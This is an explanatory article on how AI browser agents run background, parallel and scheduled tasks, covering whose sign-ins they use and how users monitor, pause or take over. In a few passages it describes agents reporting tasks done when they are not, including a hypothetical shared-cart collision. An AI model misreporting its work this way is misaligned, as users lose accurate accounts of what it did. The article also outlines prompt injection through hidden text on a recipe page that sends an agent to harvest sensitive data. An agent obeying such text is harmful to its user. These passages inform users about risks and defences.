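# Background, parallel and scheduled tasks in AI browsers

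## What it means for a browser agent to work in the background

A *browser agent* is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's request. Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Opera build such agents into their browsers (Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon), while Anthropic and OpenAI offer theirs as Chrome extensions. The requests are mostly chores, such as comparing hotel prices for two weekends or putting a recipe's ingredients into a shopping cart. McNeal (2026) reports in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Jacob Bank, a vice president at Google, gave Chrome's agent a school lottery form of more than ten pages to fill in for his daughter. A job like that takes a while, and the user can do something else meanwhile.

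### How a browser agent carries out a task

A browser agent works in a loop. Software sends a screenshot of the page to the model, along with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model picks one action, such as clicking the date field of a booking form. The browser performs the click, the page changes, and the software takes a new screenshot. The model uses it to pick the next action. The loop continues until the model judges the request complete, the task requires something only the user can supply, or the user stops it.

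Microsoft's undated help page for the agent in Edge describes the same cycle, in which Copilot, the company's AI assistant, takes screenshots to "see" a page, then selects, scrolls and types. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, since December 2025 the company's extension has also been able to read a page's DOM, the browser's internal list of everything on the page, when a programmer uses the extension to find faults.

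The agent can run this cycle without anyone watching the screen. A user who is watching may catch a wrong click before the next one, but otherwise will learn of it only from the result, if at all.

The harm an agent can do with a wrong click depends on whose accounts it can reach. When a user signs in, a website stores a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, which lets the site recognise the user. An agent in the user's own browser sends the same cookies, so the site treats its clicks as the user's. Microsoft says that Copilot is signed in wherever the user is already signed in, and that a user who wants to prevent this must first delete the cookies or start a fresh browser profile. Microsoft keeps saved passwords, autofill data and the wallet out of Copilot's reach, which makes it harder for the agent to get into further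 accounts but does not limit its access to accounts that are already open.

Chrome's agent, which Google calls auto browse, can fill in credentials from the user's password manager once the user has authorised it, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (January 2026). Sood (2026) reports in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that since July 2026 Gemini Spark, a separate Google agent that is always on, can also use the accounts and saved credentials in a user's Chrome with the user's permission.

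This access makes *prompt injection* dangerous. Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that is written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It can work because the model reads the page and the user's request together and cannot reliably tell instructions from content. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks Copilot to order the ingredients of an online recipe, where hidden text on the recipe page directs the agent to another site to collect sensitive information. *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Google trains its models to detect such attacks. Microsoft also has safeguards but still tells users to monitor Copilot's activity closely, which conflicts with the appeal of a tool that users don't have to watch.

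### Background, parallel, scheduled, cloud

People use the word "background" for at least four arrangements. They differ in whether the user is watching, how many tasks run at once, what starts a task, and whose computer the browser runs on.

A *background task* is one that a browser agent continues while the user looks at another tab, uses another program or is away. For example, a user can ask auto browse to find party supplies on Etsy for no more than $75 and add them to the cart, and then read the news in another tab while it works. If the agent works in the user's own browser, that browser generally has to stay running. When Anthropic added background tasks to its extension in September 2025, it said that Claude continues after the user switches tabs "as long as Chrome is open".

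*Parallel tasks are* two or more agent tasks in progress at the same time for one user. For example, one task might collect quotes from plumbers while another fills in a registration form for a football team. Having many tabs open does not make tasks parallel, because a single task can use several tabs. This is what Anthropic meant when it announced on 29 September 2025 that Claude could work across several tabs at once, and the user still had one job to keep track of. With two tasks, either can go wrong, and the user may get questions about both at the same moment.

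A *scheduled task* starts at a set time without a new request, and a *recurring task* is one that repeats. In *Copilot Tasks*, its announcement of the product of that name, Microsoft gives the example of an agent that searches for new rental listings every Friday and books viewings. Other scheduled tasks are much simpler. Firefox can check up to five chosen pages daily or weekly for a change, such as a sale price, and notify the user, according to Mozilla's *Skip the busywork with Smart Window*, from October 2026. The feature does not buy anything, and it checks pages only while the browser is open.

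A scheduled task can also use outdated information. Google's Gemini assistant can suggest restaurants every Friday, but it keeps using the location it had when the user set up the schedule, so a traveller gets suggestions for the wrong city. Engadget's *5 clever ways Gemini can automate everyday tasks* warned of this in October 2026.

A *cloud browser* runs on the provider's computer, and the agent uses it instead of the user's own browser. A shop owner can ask an agent to compare delivery charges on five suppliers' websites, then close the laptop while the agent keeps working. Claude Duet, which Anthropic unveiled on 21 October 2026, has its own cloud computer and web browser and keeps working after the user closes the app, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*.

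A fresh cloud browser, however, has none of the user's cookies. Windows Latest (2025) reported in October 2025 that Copilot, which then browsed on a Linux machine in Microsoft's cloud, could look for tickets but had no information about the user who wanted them. Before an agent in a cloud browser can act in a user's accounts, the user must sign in there or connect the accounts in some other way.

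Auto browse uses an AI model in the cloud, but its clicks happen on the user's device, as 9to5Google explains. It therefore does not use a cloud browser in the sense meant here. McNeal calls auto browse "cloud-based", which is true only of the model.

A single task can also combine these arrangements. The Friday search for a flat is a background task that recurs on a schedule and runs in a cloud browser, while the Etsy errand in the second tab is only a background task.

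### Ways for the user to keep a hand in

In a *confirmation request*, the agent pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse one action. Microsoft says Copilot seeks the user's attention for actions including purchases, reservations, emails and the deletion of calendar events. *Plan approval* is a single approval, given before the task starts, that covers a described set of sites and steps. In a *takeover*, the user operates the page the agent was using, then either hands it back or ends the task. The user performs the action in a takeover, whereas the agent performs it after the user allows a confirmation request.

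One task can involve several of these. Financial Express' *How to use Gemini on Android for automatically filling forms, navigating websites*, from October 2026, describes auto browse on a phone. Gemini first lists the websites it plans to visit and the information it intends to submit, and the user taps "Start Task". The agent then works in a marked tab. It stops at a payment or a password and prompts the user to review the step or take over.

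Software can do part of the checking through *automated review*, in which it allows each proposed action, blocks it or passes it to the user. Anthropic says automated systems review Claude Duet's proposed actions, partly to keep card numbers and government ID numbers from leaking, IBTimes Australia reports.

Under *supervision by exception*, the user looks at a task only when the agent asks for something or reports that it has finished. Anthropic added notifications to its extension for this purpose in September 2025. They arrive when Claude needs permission or has completed a task, and the company told users they could switch to other work in the meantime.

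### Journeys, Copilot Actions and Copilot Tasks

Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) introduced two very different functions, Copilot Actions and Journeys, on 23 October 2025. Only Copilot Actions is a browser agent.

Journeys groups the user's past browsing into topics so that the user can resume a project, such as a holiday half planned two weekends ago. As the user browses, Copilot writes a short summary of each page and combines the summaries with page titles, addresses, searches and chats to make topic cards. This is the work Microsoft means when it says on its help page that Journeys "works quietly in the background while you browse", though the phrase could be mistaken for a description of a background agent. Journeys suggests a next step and opens a chat about it, but it does not click, fill in or send anything on a website, so it does not fit any of the four arrangements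 above.

Copilot Actions performs steps on websites. Microsoft's launch examples were unsubscribing from shopping newsletters and making a restaurant reservation. In *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (13 May 2026), Microsoft renamed the function Browse with Copilot and limited it to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States.

Copilot Tasks is a separate product that runs work once, on a schedule or repeatedly, using its own computer and browser. Glavcom's *Microsoft розширила Copilot*, a Ukrainian report from September 2026, dates its preview to February 2026. Windows Central's *Copilot just launched a to‑do list that completes itself* called the difference from Copilot Actions unclear, and guessed that Tasks did more behind the scenes while Actions happened in front of the user. That guess fits Microsoft's own descriptions. A redesigned Copilot app has since added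 another name, an "Autopilot" tab that also handles recurring work, as Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot app adds Office, natural coding and automation* reported in September 2026.

### From September 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic opened its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. On 16 September it raised the number to 10,000 and let Claude keep working after the user switched tabs. Opera released Neon on 30 September, and in October Perplexity gave Comet an assistant that works in the background. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser the same month, and Microsoft added Actions and Journeys to Edge on 23 October. Anthropic added scheduled tasks and plan approval to Claude's extension on 24 November.

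Google released auto browse on 28 January 2026 to its AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. Copilot Tasks appeared in February, and auto browse reached Android phones in May.

Atlas lasted about ten months. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users until 9 August 2026 to save their bookmarks and directed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* confirms that the browser stopped working that day. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) argued that OpenAI had split Atlas between two products, not retreated as some headlines claimed. Later events support Engadget's reading. In October 2026 OpenAI upgraded the extension on every ChatGPT plan so that ChatGPT can control Chrome tabs, fill in forms and send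 messages on sites where the user is signed in.

Since September 2026, Perplexity has made Comet's control of the browser depend on what it calls Computer credits, which angered paying subscribers, according to *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026). In the same period, OpenAI presented Dots and Meta presented Muse. Tom's Guide's *7 boring jobs you can hand to an AI agent tonight* describes both as agents that run on their own computers and keep working after the user leaves. Claude Duet and Firefox's page watching followed in October.

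According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026), Microsoft announced on 17 November that Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer office jobs, could now work across websites in the business version of Edge, handing sign-ins and payments to the user. Google launched auto browse in India in October and on 3 December extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan there and in the United States.

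Over these fifteen months, agents increasingly worked out of the user's sight. In September 2025, Claude's extension could keep working in a tab the user had left, provided Chrome stayed open. By October 2026, Gemini Spark could keep working with the user's phone and laptop both switched off, according to Engadget. Agents can also now act with fewer approvals. A user of Claude's extension can approve a plan once, and Claude then carries it out, in Anthropic's words, "without asking for permission until it's done". Yet the agent may be acting under the user's name, in accounts that hold the user's money and correspondence, on pages that a stranger may have written to mislead it. This raises the question of what control users keep over actions they do not see.

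## How the browsers run background, parallel and scheduled tasks

Where the agent's browser runs mostly determines whether a task continues after the user closes their laptop and whose accounts it can use. Claude's extension, auto browse and Comet's assistants use the browser on the user's computer. Opera Neon's agent does too, although Neon divides the browser into separate workspaces. Copilot Tasks and the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work run on the provider's computers.

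### Claude in Chrome

Three of the permissions that Anthropic's extension needs from Chrome make background work possible. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, as it stood in September 2026, the "debugger" permission lets Claude click, type and take screenshots. The "tabGroups" permission lets it group the tabs it opens and give the group a different colour, so the user can tell them from personal tabs. The "alarms" permission lets it start tasks at set times.

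A user comparing three phone contracts can drag those tabs into Claude's group, where Claude can read and act on all of them while the user works in other tabs. The group organizes the tabs but does not give Claude separate cookies. If the user is signed in to a shop in a personal tab, a tab for that shop in the group is signed in to the same account.

To schedule a task, the user saves a working prompt as a *shortcut*, clicks a clock icon in the extension's panel and chooses a daily, weekly, monthly or annual run. At the set time, the extension starts the task without a new request and runs the usual loop of screenshots and clicks. In the older version of the panel, the user can also record the steps once and save the recording as a shortcut.

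Chrome has to be open and the computer awake for any of this to work. Artificial Corner's *How to Turn Claude into a 24/7 Employee* describes using Claude to collect data from a website every Tuesday and warns that scheduled tasks do not run on a sleeping computer. Anthropic's guide does not specify whether a missed task runs late or not at all, for example when someone schedules a check for seven in the morning and opens the laptop at nine.

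For some subscribers, the side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer jobs (a different product from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork). Anthropic runs Cowork sessions on its own servers, so a user can start one in the panel and continue it on a phone. Chrome still runs on the user's computer, so a user can have Claude operate it from another device only while the Claude desktop app is open and connected on that computer.

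Cowork also has scheduled tasks, which are separate from the extension's shortcuts. They run remotely, even when the computer is asleep, and Anthropic says they work with files saved to the user's Claude account and with connectors, which are direct links to services such as an email account. A nightly summary of new emails can therefore run with the laptop shut, but a nightly visit to a shop in the user's own Chrome needs the laptop to be awake. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a similar division. Anthropic says its local scheduled tasks start only when the app is open and the computer is awake, while its cloud tasks run even when the computer is off.

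On the desktop, Cowork can also use a browser built into the Claude app. This browser runs on the user's computer but keeps its own sign-ins, so Claude does not have access to logins saved in the user's ordinary browser unless the user imports them. Anthropic warns that once the user signs in to a site in the built-in browser, Claude can use that login in later Cowork sessions on that computer.

### Auto browse in Chrome

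Google's agent also works in a marked tab in the user's own Chrome, once the user has approved its plan. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, from July 2026, Gemini can work across the user's open tabs and chooses which sites to visit.

Google limits AI Pro subscribers to 20 requests a day and AI Ultra subscribers to 200. These July figures do not cover the AI Plus plan, which received auto browse in December. Google also caps how many tasks Gemini performs at the same time, but it does not give the number, and users find out when they reach it.

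Closing the task tab stops the task. This lets the user stop it quickly, but someone clearing away old tabs can also end a half-finished booking by accident. An expired login can also delay a task, unless the user has let Gemini use the password manager for that site.

Google does not describe any way to schedule auto browse. The Gemini assistant's Friday restaurant suggestions are a separate feature. A user who wants auto browse to check a price every morning has to request it each time, and each check counts towards the daily limit.

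Google also warns that Gemini may report a task as done when it is not. This mistake matters more in a background tab, where the user may look only at the report.

### Comet's background assistants and Perplexity Computer

Comet's background assistant could run tasks in parallel when Perplexity launched it in October 2025. BusinessGhana's *Perplexity’s Comet AI browser now free*, which carries TechCrunch's report on the launch, quotes a spokesperson who called it "a team of assistants". In the spokesperson's example, it sends an email, adds the cheapest tickets for a concert to the user's cart and finds the best direct flight for a given date and time. The user follows the assistants from a dashboard.

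The assistants worked on the user's computer and could also reach other apps there through what the spokesperson called "better connectors", but the report does not name the apps. TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* describes a related update to Comet Assistant, which appears beside the page. The assistant can now work across several tabs and keep working on longer tasks, and it asks the user's permission before it acts in the browser.

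At launch, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan received the background assistant. ETCentric's *Perplexity Comet Browser Free Globally and Coming to Mobile* (2025) refers to "paid subscribers", which would include those on the $20 Pro plan, but TechCrunch distinguished between the two plans and named Max.

Access now also depends on credits for Perplexity Computer. The AI Downside's *'Comet Has Been Gutted'* (2026) collected Reddit complaints about this in August 2026, three weeks before Cubbins reported the change.

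Computer is the later and larger product. Fortune (2026) reported that it launched in February 2026, again for Max subscribers first, and that it keeps its work in the cloud. Techzine's *Perplexity Computer assigns tasks to AI agents* describes Comet and Comet Assistant as its foundations. Computer divides a job among several sub-agents, so one can draft a document while another collects the figures for it. Each task has an isolated environment with its own files and browser.

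Computer can also start work without a new request. Perplexity's *What is Computer?*, from September 2026, describes scheduled jobs and jobs triggered by a condition, such as a change in a flight's status. The user knows when a scheduled job will run, but knows only what condition will start a triggered one.

According to the same page, Max subscribers receive 10,000 credits a month. Perplexity also offered a temporary bonus of 35,000 credits to Max subscribers and 4,000 to Pro subscribers. Active tasks pause when the credits run out and resume automatically once there are more. A paused flight search could therefore resume days later with outdated prices.

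Perplexity does not mention Comet in this description of Computer or say what became of the background assistants. According to Business Standard's *Perplexity brings on-device AI workflow to Macs with 'Personal computer'*, a separate Mac feature called Personal Computer works with the user's files and apps and uses Comet when it needs a website. It can run continuously on a small desktop computer that is left on. Computer therefore seems to have taken over running several tasks at once, with Comet as the browser for work on the user's own machine.

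Perplexity has continued in this direction with Teammates. *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates' AI Agents for Ongoing Projects* (Levytam, 2026) described them in November as agents that manage continuing projects and remember their context. Teammates are available to Max subscribers on the web.

### Opera Neon's Tasks

Opera Neon uses the name Task for a group of tabs that share a context. Opera's *Neon browser AI* gives the example of a trip to Lisbon. The user keeps the hotel and flight pages in one Task and can ask what to prioritise on the itinerary without specifying the trip. Opera's launch post of September 2025 compared a Task to a "mini-browser" in which the AI helps without using information from anything else the user has open.

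A user can have several Tasks open at once, but as with ordinary tabs, this alone does not make an agent work in parallel. Neon runs its parallel work mainly on Opera's servers.

One agent there, Make, builds things such as web pages, reports and simple games. It sets up a fresh environment on a computer in the cloud, installs the tools it needs and starts building, which can take 15 to 20 minutes or more. Make continues even if the user goes offline. A user could also book a hotel while Make builds a travel guide.

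Neon's research agent runs several processes for a single question, but the user has only one task to keep track of. Opera's servers split the query into smaller ones and give each to a separate "researcher", according to 9to5Mac's *Opera expands Neon’s AI toolkit with a deep research agent*. Another model, the "supervisor", then checks whether the material is sufficient and, if not, sends the agent back for more. A session typically takes 5 to 20 minutes.

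Do, the agent that clicks and types on websites, runs in the user's own browser. Opera says that Do can act "within a specific Task", where it can open and close tabs and work across them. Opera does not state that Do can act in several Tasks at once in its launch post, its help page, or its product page as it stood in October 2026. The help page mentions a glow around "active tasks", and the plural might suggest that Do can, but this is not enough to support the claim.

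Sources also disagree about whether Do has access to the user's sign-ins. AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon*, part of a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, compares Do's environment to a blank Opera browser, which would have no sign-ins. Opera says that Do works in the browser session where the user is already logged in, and presents this as an advantage over cloud agents. Opera's account is more convincing because the company built the product and describes the session the same way in two places. Tasks are therefore separate in what the AI takes into account, but they share cookies.

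Do runs locally, so Neon must be open and the computer awake. AI Agent Index reports that Do pauses for the user before it completes a transaction or downloads a file, and that Opera blocks it from high-risk pages such as banking sites. Opera keeps Do's workflows on its servers for 30 days so the user can return to them, but describes no way to schedule them.

### Copilot Tasks and the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work

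Copilot Tasks uses its own computer, so the user's laptop isn't involved once a task has begun. The user describes a job, and Copilot makes a plan, carries it out and reports back at the end. Microsoft said in its announcement that the user could pause or cancel a task at any time.

Some of Microsoft's examples go beyond a weekly appointment. Copilot could watch used-car listings around the clock and contact dealers, or monitor hotel rates and rebook when the price drops. The hotel task would wait for an event, much like a Perplexity Computer trigger, and then change a booking the user had already made.

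Such a job needs access to the user's hotel booking, and unsubscribing from promotional emails, another of the examples, needs access to a mailbox. Microsoft did not explain in the announcement whose sign-ins Copilot Tasks uses or how long they last. This is a serious gap for a recurring task, because a login that works on the first Friday may have expired by the fourth.

ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer assignments, has a cloud browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, describes a browser with its own cookies and signed-in sessions, separate from those on the user's device.

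Suppose a user asks ChatGPT on a phone to compare electricity plans. ChatGPT decides whether to use the cloud browser or a connected app. If it opens the electricity company's website, it asks for permission to use the site, then stops at the login page. The user types the password into a secure form, which sends it directly to the cloud browser without showing it to the model. Once the login is complete, including any two-factor code, ChatGPT continues in the account, and the user can switch off the phone.

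The login stays in the cloud browser until it expires or the user deletes the site's data, so the next comparison of electricity plans may run without a sign-in. If the login has expired, the task pauses until the user returns, even though OpenAI's computer is still running.

Websites can also block automated browsers, and OpenAI warns that a site may refuse ChatGPT's cloud browser even though it works normally on the user's computer. The user can then finish the task by hand on their own computer, but this defeats much of the purpose of giving it to an agent.

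OpenAI does not mention scheduling in its guide to the cloud browser. It is also unclear what happens to a running task when a subscriber's usage allowance runs out. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now share one allowance, and that one user went through a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. That user was analysing a file, so the figure does not show how quickly browsing would use up the allowance.

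Subscribers who want to use their existing logins can use the Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, from July 2026, recommends it for tasks that need the user's own Chrome profile and open tabs. The extension and the desktop app's built-in browser both run on the user's computer, but the built-in browser keeps its sign-ins separate from Chrome's.

### The products compared

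Any browser that runs on the user's computer stops when the computer sleeps, whether or not the company mentions it. In the table, "not described" means that the source in the last column does not cover the point.

| Product | Where the browser runs | Whose sign-ins it uses | What stops or pauses it | Scheduling | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | The user's Chrome | The user's | Sleep, closed Chrome, expired login | Daily, weekly, monthly or annually | Anthropic, September 2026 |
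| Auto browse | The user's Chrome | The user's, with the password manager if allowed | Sleep, closed task tab, expired login, usage limits | Not described | Google, July 2026 |
| Comet's background assistant | Comet on the user's computer | Presumably the user's | Sleep, closed Comet; later also a lack of credits | Not described | BusinessGhana, October 2025 |
| Perplexity Computer | Perplexity's cloud | Connected apps; website logins not described | Lack of credits | Set times and triggers | Perplexity, September 2026 |
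| Neon Do | Neon on the user's computer | The user's | Sleep, closed Neon, a step that needs the user | Not described | Opera, September 2025 |
| Copilot Tasks | Microsoft's cloud | Not described | The user pauses or cancels it; a request for consent | Set times and repeated runs | Microsoft, February 2026 |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | OpenAI's cloud | Logins the user makes in that browser | Expired login, a blocked site, a request to the user | Not described | OpenAI, November 2026 |

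A cloud browser can keep working while the user's laptop is asleep, but its logins can still expire. This matters most for scheduled tasks, since a website can end a session at any time and the user may not be awake to log in again when the next run begins. Claude in Chrome can use the logins the user renews in everyday browsing, but it misses a scheduled run if the laptop is closed.

### Two tasks and one shopping cart

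Parallel tasks can also interfere with each other even when every agent follows its instructions. Suppose a user is signed in to an online supermarket and starts two tasks. The dinner task is to buy lasagne ingredients for no more than $40, and the cleaning task is to buy washing powder and dishwasher tablets for no more than $30. The supermarket keeps one cart per account across all devices, so both agents use the same cart.

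1. The dinner task puts $36 of food in the cart.
2. The cleaning task adds its two products for $24, checks that they are there and goes on to compare delivery times.
3. The dinner task opens the cart before checkout and finds a total of $60, which is over its budget. It has no record of adding washing powder, treats the cleaning products as a mistake and removes them.
4. The user approves a payment of $36, and the lasagne ingredients are on their way.
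5. The cleaning task returns to an empty cart.

The agent may then add the products again, in which case the user pays for a second delivery. Or it may rely on its earlier check and report that the products are in the cart, leaving the user waiting for washing powder that was never ordered.

If the dinner task instead leaves the extra items in the cart at the third step, and the user approves the $60 total without reading the list, the supermarket sends everything. The cleaning task then finds the cart empty, treats this as a sign that its clicks failed, and orders the same products again.

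The user would have trouble working out the cause, because a mistake by Gemini could produce the same cart as in the example. Google warns that Gemini may add the wrong quantity of an item or forget one. The same thing can happen with only one agent if the user adds milk by hand while a background task is shopping.

Claude's tab group does not prevent two agents from colliding in one supermarket cart, because Chrome sends the supermarket the same cookies from every tab. Auto browse does not prevent this either. Google limits how many tasks can run at once, but two agents are enough to cause a collision. Comet's assistants were open to the same problem because they worked on the user's computer and could fill a cart as one of several tasks.

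Neon's Tasks have separate contexts, but Do uses the same signed-in session in all of them, so the lasagne Task and the cleaning Task share a cart. The separate contexts may even make the problem worse, because an agent that knows nothing about the other Task can't tell why there is washing powder in the cart. Even if Do can work in only one Task at a time, that doesn't help much, because any unpaid items the first Task leaves in the cart will still be there when the second Task runs an hour later.

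A cloud browser helps keep shopping carts separate only when the user shops as a guest. The store usually recognises a guest's cart by a cookie, so a browser with different cookies gets a different cart. A guest cart in ChatGPT's cloud browser would be separate from one in the user's own Chrome, and so would a guest cart in the browser built into the Claude app. Two ChatGPT tasks might still share a cart, because OpenAI keeps cookies from one task for use in later ones and does not describe a separate set for each task. Perplexity Computer would also separate the carts of different tasks, because, according to Techzine, each task has an isolated environment with a browser.

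Even this isolation fails once both tasks sign in to the same supermarket account, because the supermarket's servers store the cart and both browsers can change it, even from different data centres. The same would apply to Copilot Tasks if it signed in to the account, whether or not Microsoft gives each task its own browser.

The user can avoid the collision by giving both shopping lists to one agent in a single task, so that the agent's instructions account for the washing powder in the cart. The user can also pay for the first order before starting the second, or use a separate supermarket account for each.

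## How tasks report progress, stop and return control

A user has to notice that two agents have muddled a shopping cart before fixing it. How soon the user notices depends on what the browser shows about each task, and the options still available depend on how far the task has progressed.

### The states of a task

Suppose a parent asks auto browse to register a child for a Tuesday swimming course. Gemini presents a plan, and the parent clicks "Start Task". The task then runs until it finishes, stops early or needs something from the parent. The table shows the task in seven states, based on Google's instructions from July 2026 and 9to5Google's description of the feature at launch.

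| State | What the parent sees | What the parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The plan for the task | Check it and start the task |
| Running | An icon and a glow on the task's tab, and a list of steps in the side panel | Watch, use other tabs, take over or stop the task |
| Waiting for the user | "Check your task" at the top of the browser | Answer, take over or stop the task |
| Taken over | The swimming school's page, ready for clicks and typing | Do some steps, then give the task back or stop it |
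| Resumed | The same as when running | The same as when running |
| Stopped | A page on which the agent no longer works | Finish by hand or start a new task |
| Finished | Gemini's message that the task is done | Check the result on the website |

In a June 2026 copy of the source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, a task can be in one of nine states. These fall into three groups: the agent controls the task's tabs, the user controls them, or the task is over. The agent and the user never have control at the same time. While the agent has control, the parent can look at the registration form but can't click or type in it.

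A running task alternates between "acting", when Chrome carries out a click or another action, and "reflecting", when the agent has the result and chooses what to do next. During both, Chrome keeps the tab awake and treats it as visible, even if the user is in another tab. Otherwise, the task could be delayed because browsers usually slow down hidden tabs.

While the agent waits for an answer, the parent can reply in Gemini's panel, but the form usually stays locked. The parent has to take over to correct a misspelled name. By July 2026, Chromium's programmers had added an exception that gives the user control of the page during some of these waits.

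A task can end as finished, cancelled or failed, and cannot be restarted after that. A parent who stops the registration by mistake therefore has to make a new request. An earlier version of the code, which the Linux distribution Debian keeps as *actor_task.h*, had only five states and a single ending for every task. The newer code distinguishes a registration the parent cancelled from one that failed.

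"Finished" describes only how the agent's run ended. Gemini may report a task as done when it is not, so the swimming school may have no registration.

The parent may also end the task by accident. Google's instructions mention the Stop button and closing the task tab, but Chromium's list of reasons for a stop also includes shutting down the browser, starting a new chat and loading an earlier one. Opening a new chat to ask for a pancake recipe could therefore end the registration, although the list alone does not show that every new chat stops a task.

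### Progress displays and notifications

Chrome shows a running task in several places. 9to5Google reported that, at launch, Gemini displayed "Task started" and opened a tab marked with a cursor and a sparkle. Another indicator appeared at the top right of the window. The side panel listed each step in what Google calls a work log (*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker, 2025). A "Switch tabs" link beside the task in the chat takes the user to the page.

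The parent can learn by reading the work log that the agent picked the Thursday course, but in another tab they see only the icon, which looks the same whether the agent has chosen well or badly. "Check your task" appears when the agent needs attention. Google describes it as a notice at the top of the browser, so a parent writing in another program may not see it for some time, and the registration will wait until then.

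Chromium's code also measures how long each task runs with at least one of its tabs visible and how long it runs with none. Google could use these figures to see how much work its agent does in the background. The visible time would overstate how long people watch the agent, because a tab can be visible when the user isn't looking at it.

If the user enables notifications, Anthropic's extension can show them on the desktop, outside the browser, and play a sound when Claude needs attention. Anthropic does not describe how much information they contain. They do not cover mistakes that Claude has not recognised. If Claude chooses the wrong swimming course and has no question about it, the first alert the user gets will report that the task is complete.

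Perplexity called the dashboard for Comet's background assistant "mission control", according to Business Today's *Perplexity opens Comet Browser to all users, adds background assistant for Max* (2025). A central list saves the user from searching through tabs, but the user still has to open it. Business Today does not describe what the dashboard showed for each task. If it showed only that an email task was complete, the user would have to open the sent message to see what the assistant wrote.

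Comet gives more detail for tasks in the foreground. AI Agent Index's *Comet* describes a tinted browser window and a sidebar that shows the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. This could help a user understand why the agent chose Thursday, for example because it read the Tuesday course as full. But a user who follows every line can't do much else at the same time.

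Perplexity launched Teammates, its agents for ongoing projects, in November 2026. Each teammate has an entry in the sidebar of Computer that shows what it is doing and what it has finished, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks*. The teammate notifies the user when there is a decision to make, and the user can ask it for a status update. The update comes from the same agent that did the work, so if the agent misread a page, it may repeat the mistake.

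Copilot Tasks depends more on the closing report. Microsoft said in February 2026 that the user can also review a task while it runs, but gave no details of what the report contains. In Microsoft's example of planning a birthday party, Copilot books a venue, sends invitations and collects replies. A report that said only that the venue was booked and twelve guests were coming would arrive after the invitations had gone out, and would not show whether Copilot had rejected a cheaper venue or misread a guest's reply.

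ChatGPT's cloud browser reports its progress in the conversation. OpenAI tells users to check the screenshots as the task runs, and to check the result and its sources before relying on it. Users can compare the screenshots and sources with ChatGPT's summary. For example, a screenshot of a swimming school's confirmation page is better evidence that a child has a place than the summary alone.

All these companies face the same problem in deciding how much to report. More notices would help users catch more errors, but each one interrupts them.

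### The record that remains afterwards

A parent who later finds the wrong course in the calendar can check which pages Gemini visited. Chrome lists them in the ordinary browsing history, with an icon that distinguishes them from the user's own visits. The conversation stays in Gemini Apps Activity, Google's record of chats with Gemini, where the user can also delete it.

The history is useful because the browser writes it, so it doesn't depend on the model describing its own work correctly. But it lists pages, not clicks, so the parent can see from this entry that Gemini opened the registration form on Monday afternoon, but not which course it selected or whether it pressed the final button. Chromium's code also logs every change of task state in an internal journal, which Google does not mention in its instructions to users.

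Anthropic saves sessions of its newer side panel in the user's Cowork history. OpenAI kept a fuller visual record for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, since withdrawn, that worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, screenshots and the agent's browsing history stayed in the conversation until the user deleted them, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days.

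Those screenshots could show the form with Thursday selected. They also captured whatever else was on the page, such as the child's date of birth, so a better record meant that OpenAI held more personal information. The compliance logs that OpenAI supplied to companies using the product included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions on the virtual computer.

The website's record matters most when it differs from Gemini's report. If Gemini reports that the child has a place but the swimming school's account page shows none, the school will go by its own list.

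### Stopping, pausing, redirecting and taking over

Stopping a task ends it permanently. In Chrome, the user can stop a task by clicking Stop in Gemini's panel or closing the task's tab. Chromium's code then cancels any actions still in progress and releases the task's tabs, so the user can use the page or close it.

Pausing keeps the task but holds back the agent's next action. In Chromium's code, pausing also lets the user operate the page, and Chrome refuses any action the agent sends during the pause. Other products may offer a pause without giving the user control. Users can pause Copilot Tasks, but Microsoft does not say whether they can click in the browser where the tasks run. A user who notices a wrong date on a restaurant booking might therefore be able to pause the task but not fix the date directly.

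Redirecting leaves the agent in charge and changes its instructions. A user can message a Perplexity teammate and tell it to work on something else. OpenAI likewise said users could guide ChatGPT agent during a task. If the parent writes "Tuesday, not Thursday", the message affects only what the agent does next. If Thursday is already selected on an earlier page of the form, the agent has to go back and change it.

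In a takeover, the parent changes the course by hand. This is usually more reliable for correcting one field, because the agent doesn't have to interpret a message. A message works better when the agent has misunderstood something that would affect many later steps, such as which town to search for courses.

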